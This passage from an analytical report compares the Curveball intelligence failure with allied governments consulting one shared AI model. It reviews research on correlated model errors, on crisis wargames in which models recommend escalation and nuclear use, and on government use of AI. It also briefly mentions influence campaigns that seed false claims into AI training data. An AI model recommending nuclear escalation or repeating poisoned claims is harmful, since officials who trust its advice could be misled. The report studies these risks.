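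A prompt can also cause shared errors. In the Fermi experiment, some models' runs used different versions of the prompt, and answers from the same run tended to err in the same direction. For one model, qwen3-8b, the correlation between answers from the same run was 0.65, even after the researchers subtracted the model's average error on each question across all runs. If two governments adopted the same supplier's standard instructions, they could share errors from the instructions as well as from the model.

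Neither experiment reproduces the position of allied governments that each have their own secret reports. Begin and colleagues gave the copies different roles but the same question, and every copy answered from what the model had learned in training. Separate reports could lead copies to different answers and lower the correlation well below 0.44. The correlation could also stay high if the model made the same mistake with every report, for instance by taking technical detail as a sign that a source was honest. A closer test would give each copy different reports about the same event and compare their answers with the correct one, known only to the experimenters.

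### Different models

Governments could try to avoid the problem by buying models from different companies. The largest study of whether this works is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Kim, Garg and colleagues used results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Whenever two models were both wrong, they checked whether the models had chosen the same wrong answer.

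On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would have produced 33%. On HuggingFace, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figure was 42%, against 12.7% for random choice. The HuggingFace figure was lower but further above chance, because most of the questions had ten options.

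Several things predicted a higher rate:

- **The same company.** This added about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm.
- **The same basic architecture.** This added about 8 points on HuggingFace, the only leaderboard of the two with the necessary information.
- **Similar size.** This also went with more agreement on HuggingFace.
- **Accuracy.** The more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistake, even if they came from different companies.

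A government would most want to compare the most accurate models, but these are also the most likely to share the errors they still make. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank applicants. Firms did best with each developer's latest model, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of models chosen at random. A government may therefore not gain by choosing a less accurate model just because it makes different mistakes.

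On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and in 99.9% of those cases they chose the same wrong answer. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. As with the reports on Niger, a buyer could not have told from the product names whether they were separate sources.

Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.396 between their four small models, compared with 0.679 within a model. By the formula, ten different models would count as 2.2 advisers instead of 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a very similar result with nine larger models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In his main test, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, in 1,000 examples. He treated the most popular answer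 among 100 people as correct.

The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 examples, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such example. In two further tests, the effective number of independent models was 2.35 and 2.48, and the best single model beat the majority. The effective number for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8, but the comparison favored them because their majority also defined the right answers.

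Kohli's nine models agreed unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 examples and were right on 90.9% of those. The majority answer was right only 72% of the time overall, so unanimity was still a useful sign that an answer was correct. But given the models' accuracy, a user who assumed their errors were independent would have expected unanimous answers to be right 99.99% of the time.

A user cannot tell from the votes whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong, but how often its members disagree over many questions can be a clue. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if twenty independent advisers were each right 90% of the time, at least two would dissent from the rest on about 61% of questions. A large panel that rarely splits is either answering easy questions or making judgments that are not independent. The researchers use the term "dissent deficit" for the shortage of dissent that remains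 after allowing for easy questions and unequal accuracy.

In a test of Colombian law, a vote among models also missed correct answers that some of them had given. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of questions. The majority was right on 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Counting votes gave no extra weight to the best model, just as it gave none to the Energy Department, which knew most about the aluminum tubes and dissented.

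### Shared errors in forecasts

Forecasting resembles intelligence work more than answering exam questions does. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about whether an event would happen by a given date. The outcomes were known by the time of the test. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77 and hardly changed when Spiro removed 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

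At this correlation, three models count as about 1.18 advisers by the formula, although Spiro gives 1.3. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who gave 70% for every question would have perfectly correlated errors, however they had arrived at 70%, because the same outcomes would surprise both. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects events that were hard to predict. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from an earlier study that used different questions.

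| Advisers | Test | Correlation of errors | What three would count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, same prompt | Begin and colleagues: common misconceptions | 0.679 | 1.27 |
| One model, different roles | Begin and colleagues: common misconceptions | 0.44 | 1.6 |
| Different small models | Begin and colleagues: common misconceptions | 0.396 | 1.7 |
| Different larger models | Kohli: relations between sentences | 0.391 | 1.7 |
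| Different larger models | Spiro: forecasts | 0.77 | 1.18 |

Spiro measured the size and direction of errors in probabilities, while the other two studies recorded only whether an answer was right or wrong. The higher figure for forecasts therefore does not mean that different models are more alike than copies of one model.

Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had passed to people. He compared the Metaculus community's forecasts on 179 questions before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The forecasts had moved toward the models' predictions, but also toward the actual outcomes. After accounting for the movement toward the outcomes, he found no significant influence from the models. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size he estimated, so it is weak evidence that there was none. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the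 models and had less reason to defer to them than ordinary users would.

Spiro suggests that the errors passed in the other direction, from human writing to the models. Before ChatGPT, the community's biases already varied by topic in much the same way as the models' did, with a correlation of 0.87, but this comparison is tentative because it covers only five topics. If he is right, a model will often agree with an analyst's mistaken belief because both learned it from similar sources, so its agreement should add little to the analyst's confidence.

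### The dispute over baselines

Judging whether models agree too much requires a baseline, an estimate of how much they would agree if they were independent. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the findings depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the leaderboard study. A simple baseline uses only each model's accuracy and ignores that some questions are harder than others. Even independent advisers will tend to fail together on hard questions.

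Differences in difficulty between questions can greatly increase how often models are wrong together. Suppose two models always get the easy half of a set of questions right, and on the other half each is wrong 60% of the time, independently of the other. Each is then wrong on 30% of all questions, and both are wrong on 18%, twice the 9% expected if their errors were independent across the whole set. Their errors have a correlation of 0.43, slightly more than Begin and colleagues found between different models, even though the two models err independently on any given question.

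Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the HELM and HuggingFace data with a baseline that included an estimate of each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of right and wrong answers look independent. Researchers therefore cannot determine from statistics alone how much of the agreement is excessive, and they have to justify what they allow the baseline to explain.

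Their second experiment makes the reanalysis less reassuring. They had estimated difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so a weakness shared by all the models would make a question look hard. When they included only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the excess correlation almost disappeared. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. They could not tell whether the models on Helm were independent or too similar for the method to detect their dependence. On HuggingFace, which has a wider range of models, some shared structure remained. The models formed two clusters that matched their developers and families better than their accuracy or strengths in particular subjects.

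The disagreement is partly about what counts as difficulty. Jo and colleagues estimated it separately for each answer option, so in their baseline a tempting wrong answer can count as part of the question's difficulty. Kim and colleagues would say that models that all chose that answer shared an error, and the same data can fit both descriptions.

Kohli measured the difficulty of each example by how much 100 people had disagreed about it, so the measure did not depend on the models. In his main test, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent models would have achieved. With finer categories of difficulty, it explained 13.5%. Across his datasets, between 66% and 87% of the gap remained unexplained. This suggests that the models often failed together for reasons other than the difficulty people had with the examples. But an example can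 be easy for people and hard for language models, so the result does not refute Jo and colleagues.

A government judging the value of a second opinion has to allow for the chance that both models are wrong together, whatever the cause. The cause matters more when the government chooses a remedy. If a question is hard for everyone, another model or a human analyst may also get it wrong, and the government should be less confident. If the models fail because their training was similar, an adviser with a different background is more likely to catch the mistake.

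### What could make joint errors rarer

Part of the similarity between copies comes from a late stage of training called preference optimization, in which developers train a model to favor the kinds of answers that people or other models rated better. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after this stage. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an openly available model, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy rose from 68% to 78%. Skipping this stage would make the copies' errors more independent but also more frequent.

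*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines mathematically whether a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. Training more models on the same data may not help if they fail because the data lack the necessary information. The researchers proved that, in the worst case, reducing the chance of a joint failure to a small γ requires multiplying the amount of data by a factor that grows with log(1/γ).

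The proof uses a rare kind of case that may be absent from the dataset. If such cases make up 1% of the population, a random sample of 100 will contain none about 37% of the time. The figure falls to about 5% for a sample of 300 and less than 1% for a sample of 500. Every model trained on a sample without such cases can make the same mistake on them.

If the failures come from chance events in training, such as the random starting values, repeated training can help. The second theorem requires a stable training method. With the same random choices but a fresh sample of data, the method must give the same answer on a particular case with probability at least 1 − r. Let q be the chance that a single trained model is wrong on that case, and let q be below one-half. Then, for at least a fraction 1 − √r of possible datasets, the chance that k separately trained models are all wrong is at most:

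(2q + √r)^k

When q is 10% and r is 1%, the limit for three models is 0.3³, or 2.7%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. The limit is useful only when 2q + √r is less than 1. Such stable methods also need a lot of data, and Cohen and colleagues note that training each model on a separate part of a larger dataset is usually more efficient.

These theorems concern programs that sort cases into two classes, so they do not give an error rate for a language model that advises a ministry. They also assume that the developer trains each model separately, whereas governments that license the same model all use the result of one training run. Asking that model again at a higher temperature changes how it picks its words but does not retrain it.

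## AI advice in simulated crises and in government use

Researchers can count a language model's mistakes only on questions with known answers. Crisis decisions rarely have known answers, so experiments record which action a model recommends, whether it recommends the same action when asked again, and whether other models agree. The results give some idea of the advice several governments might get from one model. There is much less public evidence about which governments use the same models, and for what.

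### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight nations, all run on the same model. They tested five models this way, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each of 14 turns, every nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. Each simulation started with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. With most of the models, the nations escalated even without an incident. Arms races developed, the jumps in violence were hard to predict, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons.

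Rivera and colleagues used one model for all eight nations in each simulation, which might resemble a world in which every government has the same adviser. They ran no simulations with a mix of models for comparison, so their results cannot show whether eight different models would have escalated less.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. Three OpenAI models then played the same crisis, with 80 games for each version of the experiment. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 came that close on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models resembled the experts less. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon and, later in the crisis, to increase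 weapons production.

Each model simulated a discussion among a team of six, whose members agreed far too easily, in what the paper calls a "farcical harmony". Describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the team decided. If current models behave the same way, a government could not get advice suited to its own leaders just by describing them in the prompt.

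### Whether one model gives the same advice twice

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from American and Chinese developers on 151 scenarios. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences to the text. They gave every model each prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. About half the scenarios were about escalation, and in these the model could recommend no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The others dealt with arms control, stopping another country's nuclear program, and whether a country should build its own nuclear weapons.

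On escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. The models were far from choosing at random, since five random picks among five options would all match less than 0.2% of the time. The researchers shuffled the order of the options for each run, which may explain some of the disagreement, although the models showed only a slight preference for particular positions.

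Suppose two allied governments consult the same model, which recommends a nuclear threat in 40% of runs and something milder in 60%. If each government asks once, they will get the same kind of advice 52% of the time. If each asks 21 times and takes the more common answer, they will agree about 71% of the time, usually on the milder advice. The extra answers make agreement more likely without giving either government new evidence about the crisis. If each asked once and they got different answers, that would not show that their advisers were independent, because chance alone could have produced the difference.

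Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, so a consistent model is not necessarily cautious. DeepSeek was the least consistent. For 78% of its nuclear recommendations, it chose a non-nuclear option in at least one other run of the same prompt. A ministry that ran such a prompt only once could easily miss this variation.

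### Whether different models lean the same way

The eight models differed most on escalation, where 27 of the 28 possible pairs differed significantly. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% of its answers, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so in 23%. No pair differed significantly on whether a country should build nuclear weapons, because the models advised against it about 99% of the time. Consulting a second model on that question would have added almost nothing, and even one model would not have added much, since its answer hardly depended on the scenario.

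Two models could also be similar on one subject and very different on another. DeepSeek and GLM were the most alike on escalation but among the least alike on arms control. A government that wanted a second model with different tendencies would have to test both models on the kind of question it planned to ask.

Two models from the same company can give different advice. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, gave seven models from 2024 a total of 66,473 questions based on 400 scenarios. When the options were to use force, threaten it or do neither, the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models chose force at a rate 26% higher than the larger one. Two governments could truthfully report using the same model family and still receive quite different recommendations. The models again differed most on escalation, the only subject on which the differences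 were statistically significant.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four exercises that American university students had played, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. The models' agreement with one another scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding the students' choices lowered the score only to 0.39, so the models agreed with one another hardly more than they agreed with the students. Both kinds of agreement fell in the second round. If this holds in real crises, governments using different models would get their most similar advice at the start. The evidence is modest, with 63 decisions in the first round and 45 in the second.

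The six models gave similar explanations even when they chose different actions. The explanations were mostly about cooperation, stability and reducing risk, and rarely about how to defeat an adversary. This part of the finding depends on another model, GPT-4o, which classified the explanations. Solopova and colleagues checked only some of them by hand. All six models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first.

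*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives a clearer case of models from different companies leaning the same way. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating choice any of them made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of all moves. If the models behaved as they did in the games, a government that consulted all three would hear no new argument for making a concession.

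Payne also had each model play one game against a copy of itself, roughly as if both sides in a crisis had the same adviser. Claude's game turned nuclear by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. GPT-5.2's game lasted 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling, such as putting forces on alert. But Claude's scenario was a contest between a rising and a declining power, while GPT-5.2's was a test of an alliance. Because each model played only one such game and the scenarios differed, the results can't show how much of the contrast came from the models.

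A shared leaning is also not necessarily a mistake, since human experts might have advised against building nuclear weapons just as consistently. The 2026 benchmark by Jensen and colleagues had no expert answers for comparison and did not treat any option as correct, so its results show how similar the models' advice would be but not how often it would be wrong.

### How the country, language and wording change the advice

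Governments would rarely ask a shared model exactly the same question, because each would ask on its own behalf, and the country's name alone can change the answer. In the 2026 benchmark, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. Seven of the eight models had their highest rate for North Korea.

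In the 2025 benchmark, by contrast, when the only choice was whether to use force, three models recommended it to the United States and Britain more than half the time, while no model did so for China, India or Russia. The two results are compatible, because a model could recommend airstrikes more readily to Washington than to other governments, but nuclear threats less readily. The benchmarks also tested different models, which may explain part of the difference.

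Some of these differences could be good advice. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and China has a policy of not using nuclear weapons first. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned that policy. But a model may also have picked up associations with a country's name that are unrelated to the country's policy, and the benchmark cannot separate their effect from that of the policy itself.

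Language can matter even more. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a fictional country in the last round of a game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory. Touchent ran each version of the game 30 times in each of four languages. In the version where the country was already winning comfortably and had no need to launch, Gemini Pro 3.1 recommended launching in 53% of the English runs, 13% of the Japanese runs and all of the French runs. American, Japanese and French officials who consulted that model in their own languages could have received very different advice about the same situation.

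Translating a prompt might slightly change its meaning, so Touchent also kept the prompt in English and changed only the language in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to reason. The model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. It had launched in 40% of the English runs without such an instruction, so the one sentence telling it to reason in English more than doubled the launch rate, though the situation and the language were the same. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

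Differences of this kind would make allied governments' answers less alike without making them more reliable. If two governments disagree because one wrote in French, neither learns anything about the adversary from the disagreement. The disagreement might at least make officials suspicious of the model, which agreement would not do.

Other changes in wording would probably affect every government in a crisis at once. Payne found that GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it became much more aggressive and won 75% of them. He concedes that he cannot fully isolate the effect of the deadlines because they came with particular scenarios. Allies in a real crisis often face the same deadline, and each would probably mention it in its prompt. If a deadline does make a model more aggressive, all the governments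 using that model could receive more aggressive advice at the same time.

In the 2026 benchmark, a warning that the country's survival was at stake, along with a mention of a strategic nuclear strike, had a smaller effect. It significantly raised the rate of nuclear threats and nuclear use for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Even instructions meant to restrain a model can fail. Lamparth and colleagues told the models that the president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels more often with these priorities in the briefing than without them.

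### How far the results depend on the experiment

GPT-5.2 took part in several of these experiments, and its behavior differed enormously between them:

| Experiment | Situation | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Final round against a rival that cannot retaliate | Nuclear launch in 93% to 100% of runs |
| Payne, with a deadline | Crisis between two nuclear powers, ending on a fixed turn | Tactical nuclear use in every game |
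| Payne, without a deadline | Open-ended crisis between two nuclear powers | Tactical nuclear use in 17% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | One decision with five options | Nuclear use in less than 2% of answers |

The studies' designs explain much of this. Partly because some models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes, Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game and told the models that their leaders expected them to win. The 2026 benchmark described a crisis in more realistic terms and offered several milder options. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models could negotiate, match an opponent's move or escalate, and they escalated only once in more than 700 decisions. They took more risks when the situation was described in terms of losses, but usually by matching the opponent.

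These experiments suggest that a language model's advice depends heavily on how the question is asked. No single experiment is enough to conclude that language models are warlike or cautious, and a test with one set of instructions may not reveal how a model will advise a government that uses another.

### What a simulated crisis leaves out

In most of these experiments the model's choice was the outcome, whereas in a real government it would pass through officials who could ignore it, rewrite it or ask what it was based on. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which tests ideas from international relations theory on models, says that its main aim is not to claim that models behave like human leaders or states.

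Ministers also have choices that the 2026 benchmark did not offer, such as consulting allies, sending a private signal or asking for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 28 of 72 answers on the other subjects. On arms control, all 14 answers that rejected the listed options proposed conditional cooperation. So some of the disagreement between models may come from having to choose between two options when they would have recommended a compromise. The lack of an option to consult allies is especially important here, because that is how governments would discover that they had received the same advice.

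The benchmarks also gave the models a description of what had happened and tested what they recommended in response. In the Iraq case, the allies made their mistake earlier, when they believed false reports. Sensible advice on a clearly described crisis is not evidence that a model would have doubted those reports. Giving each copy of a model separate reports, as proposed earlier, would come closer to testing this, especially if some of the reports secretly came from the same source.

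The benchmarks also did not measure how people would interpret a second government's agreement. Researchers could test this by giving two teams of officials different secret files, letting both consult the same model, and then telling each team what the other had concluded. They could measure whether the officials became more confident, and whether learning that the other team had used the same model reduced that confidence. The results might depend on how the model was set up, since Jensen and colleagues warn that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic model they tested.

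### Which governments use the same models

The public record is fullest for the United States. In July 2025 the Department of Defense engaged Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it use AI in national security work, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. At first, Anthropic's Claude was the only model cleared for the department's classified operations, according to Mediafax's *Google autorizează Pentagonul să utilizeze inteligența sa artificială pentru operațiuni clasificate*, a Romanian report that cites Le Figaro. In late February 2026, after a dispute over limits on military use, the administration decided to end its contracts with Anthropic, and the department made agreements with OpenAI, Google and reportedly xAI.

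In April, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, confirmed that the department was expanding its use of Google's Gemini for classified work. "Overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing," he said (quoted in Business Today, *US military expands Google AI partnership for classified work*). On August 31 the department announced that ChatGPT and Grok were joining Gemini on GenAI.mil, its portal for staff (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Having three models on one portal protects the department if a supplier withdraws, but it protects against a model's errors only if staff put the same question to more than one model.

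How governments use a model matters as much as which model they use. They can ask it to summarize and draft, to assess what is probably true, or to advise on what to do about it. Summarizing and drafting are the least ambitious of these tasks, though a summary can omit a warning that a report is unconfirmed. Most of the uses that the Department of Defense and the press have described sound like summarizing and drafting. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* describes the military version of ChatGPT as a day-to-day assistant, and Stanley said that AI tools were saving thousands of working hours a week. The news that Gemini handles classified work doesn't show whether the model summarizes the material or assesses it.

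Some reports suggest more ambitious uses. Rivera and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report from July 2023 that the department was testing five language models as planners in a simulated conflict. Blaze Media's *Why Big Tech's biggest just signed on* (2026) repeats claims that the American military used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in strikes on Iran. Blaze Media is a weak source for this, and it does not explain what Claude did. Claude could have translated documents, assessed intelligence or helped choose targets, and these uses would have very different implications.

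Among American allies, the clearest overlap is with Australia. Its government has added models from Google, Nvidia and other companies to GovAI, its AI platform for public servants, according to iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more*. Google therefore supplies AI models to both governments, but it makes several models, and GovAI serves the public service in general. So the announcement is not evidence that Australian intelligence analysts or cabinet officials use the same version of Gemini as the Pentagon, or that they use it to assess threats.

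Britain's Ministry of Defence does not keep a central record of where its staff use AI in policy documents, according to its answer to a freedom-of-information request in November (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). The ministry leaves individual staff to verify what a model produces. A careful official can catch an invented fact by checking, but would have no reason to suspect a shared error if an allied ministry's paper, written with the same model, seemed to confirm the result.

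### Whether two governments have relied on one model in a crisis

None of these public accounts shows two governments relying on the same model for a judgment in a crisis. They document a common supplier for the United States and Australia and routine use within the Pentagon, and they include a poorly sourced claim that one government used a model in military operations. They do not rule out a shared judgment, because governments would probably keep such use secret, and an official might consult a model while drafting an assessment without telling anyone.

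Existing promises about human control would not prevent it either. The United States and Britain are among seven nuclear-armed states that have said, in some form, that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues point out that models could still influence the assessments and options that reach those humans. Two leaders could each make their own decision, as promised, after reading papers that the same model had helped to write. British officials could not later check this in a central Ministry of Defence record and would have to ask the people who wrote the papers.

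## Where the comparison between Curveball and a shared AI model holds and where it fails

There is no known case of two governments relying on one AI model in a crisis, so any comparison with Curveball has to rest on the Iraq record and on experiments. A few writers have connected AI with the Iraq failure. *What AI Can and Can't Do for US Intelligence*, a Cipher Brief article from about twenty years after the invasion, argues that AI can answer questions but cannot ensure that they are the right ones. Its example is the October 2002 estimate, in which the agencies asked what evidence there was that Iraq had banned weapons. The article suggests that they might have reached more nuanced judgments by asking how confident they were. But the estimate did state the agencies' confidence, which was high for chemical and biological weapons. The article's warning still matters for allies, who would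 probably ask a model similar questions in a shared crisis.

Delegation Risk Framework's *Intelligence Community Failures*, a web page that draws lessons for AI from intelligence history, makes the comparison more directly. It treats the agencies' shared assumptions about Iraq and their reliance on Curveball as two kinds of "entanglement". It also claims that confident agreement often goes with lower accuracy, citing Iraq, the Soviet collapse and the Yom Kippur War. All three are known failures, so they cannot show how often confident agreement is right. In Kohli's test, models were more likely to be right when they agreed unanimously.

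Two articles in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* describe related dangers without mentioning Curveball. Barnes (2026), a retired CIA officer, argues in the book review *Language Machines* that language models undermine the usual methods of judging a source. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, worries that they will push analysts toward the same mainstream interpretations. Both write about American intelligence. The comparison below extends their arguments to several governments, which is this report's inference from the Iraq record and the experiments on models.

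### What a shared model would have in common with Curveball

An intelligence assessment normally carries the name of the national body that approved it. A reader of the American estimate and the British dossier could not tell that both relied on Curveball. Readers would have the same problem if officials in two capitals wrote such papers with the same AI model. The problem could be worse with a model. Analysts in Washington and London knew that the reports on mobile plants came from Germany, but an official may use a model without recording it. A ministry may also not know which model its software uses, if a contractor built the software around another company's model.

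Allies could solve much of this problem by asking each other which models they use. They could answer more freely than the BND could about Curveball, because naming a supplier usually reveals much less than identifying an informant.

The BND kept its allies from questioning Curveball. Governments that license a commercial model can question it as often as they like, but they usually can't examine its training data or follow how it reached an answer. Barnes compares this to analyzing a document without being able to verify where it came from. Asking the model for its reasons helps only partly. Solopova and colleagues found that six models gave similar explanations even when they chose different actions, so an explanation may not reveal why the model chose its answer.

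WINPAC's analysts defended Curveball partly because his reports were detailed and technically sound. Pfaff warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and may accept them uncritically when short of time. Detail is even weaker evidence in a model's answer than in an informant's report, because an informant who invents a weapons plant must work to make it plausible. Suppose that 90% of honest informants and 60% of fabricators could supply the detail that Curveball did. The detail would then multiply the odds that a source was honest by 1.5. If a model writes equally detailed answers whether it is right or wrong, the detail should not change a reader's confidence. Checking the details would still help, as it could have with the wall at Djerf al Nadaf.

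Two governments that consulted one model could also mistake each other's conclusions for separate confirmation, as allies did over Iraq. The model would also create a new route for circular reporting. Suppose Washington writes an assessment with a model and sends it to London, where officials ask the same model whether the assessment is sound. The answer may well be yes, because the model is interpreting the evidence the same way twice. London then tells Washington that it agrees. In the "vicious circle" that the Israeli inquiry feared, an assessment would at least have passed through another country's analysts before it came back. Pfaff sees a similar risk for a single analyst, because generative AI can enter her reasoning repeatedly and affect both how she frames a problem and how she answers it.

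Errors could also remain in finished papers after someone had corrected the model. The American agencies could not easily find the papers that relied on the fabricating major, and a government would face a larger search if it learned that its model had given too much weight to, say, technical reports from defectors. The CIA and Defense HUMINT had 101 of Curveball's reports to recall. A widely used model might have given thousands of answers, most of them sound, and officials would have to work out which ones the fault had affected. If the supplier had since replaced the model, they might be unable to rerun the questions on the old version.

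### How a model differs from an informant

Curveball supplied evidence, whereas a ministry would often use a model to interpret evidence it already had. In that role the model resembles the analysts' assumption, inherited from 1991, that Iraq was hiding its weapons. After the agencies recalled Curveball's reports, analysts could reconsider the case without them. They could not withdraw the assumption in the same way, because it came from no single report and affected how they read all of them. For the same reason, tracing every report to its origin would better protect a government against another Curveball but could still miss a fault in a shared model, which might lead two governments to misjudge unrelated informants in the same way.

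The JIC disagreed with most American agencies about the aluminum tubes, which was a sign that the evidence was ambiguous. If both governments had relied on one model's interpretation, that sign might have disappeared. The model might also have given both of them the right answer, by matching the tubes to Iraq's declared rockets. Sharing a model spreads its good reasoning as well as its bad, so the value of sharing depends on how often the model is right about that kind of question.

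A model does sometimes supply evidence, such as when an analyst asks how thick the wall of an Iraqi rocket is and it answers from its training data. If it gave several governments the same wrong figure, it would be a shared source in the same sense as Curveball. The Army's rocket specialists made this kind of factual mistake when they judged that the walls of Iraq's aluminum tubes were too thick for a rocket.

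Governments can also give one model different secret reports and instructions, whereas the services that received Curveball's reports all got versions of one story. The model's answers should differ where the evidence does, but how much this helps depends on how different the reports are. If Germany, Britain and the United States had each given Curveball's reports, and nothing else, to the same model in 2002, they would have shared both the source and the reasoning, and the second and third answers would have added nothing. Different instructions seem to protect less, since copies with distinct roles still made many of the same mistakes in the experiments.

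Brenner (2026) objects in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that much discussion of AI treats it as "a Single Thing", like a great oracle. Two allied ministries that both say they consulted AI may have used very different systems. They need to compare the models, versions, instructions and evidence before deciding how far their advice overlaps.

A government can also test a model before a crisis, which would have been much harder with Curveball. He could learn from his questioners what they wanted to hear, but a tester can start each session with a fresh copy of the model that retains nothing from earlier sessions. The Curveball file would make a poor test, since the model's training data probably includes accounts of the case. Testers could write files on invented informants, some honest and some not, and count how often the model judged the fabricators credible. If it did so for 20% of 200 fabricators,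 its true rate on similar files would probably be between about 14% and 26%. Allies could share the results without revealing any secrets.

Barnes thinks language models may help analysts generate hypotheses and challenge assumptions, but that analysts should not use them for final estimates until users can see how the models reason. A good test record would partly answer his concern, because a government can learn how often an adviser is wrong without knowing why. But the record would apply only to questions like those tested, and a crisis may raise new ones. Barnes also suggests studying a model's errors to find the assumptions it absorbed in training. If allies did this together, they might discover a shared bias before they had to rely on the model.

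Curveball had something to gain by lying, but a model may have no motive to deceive. That removes one danger, but it also means analysts can't judge the source by asking what it stands to gain. Other people may still have a motive to deceive through the model. Lawfare describes influence campaigns that publish false claims mainly to get them into AI models. Several governments that consult the same model could then end up relying on the same false source.

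### The rules on sources after the Iraq failure

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, to make someone responsible for the quality of finished intelligence. According to Harvard's Belfer Center (2024), this led to formal standards for analysis across all the agencies. ODNI issued the standards in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (*ICD 203*) and revised them in 2015. *ICD 203* directs analysts to identify the sources and methodologies behind their judgments.

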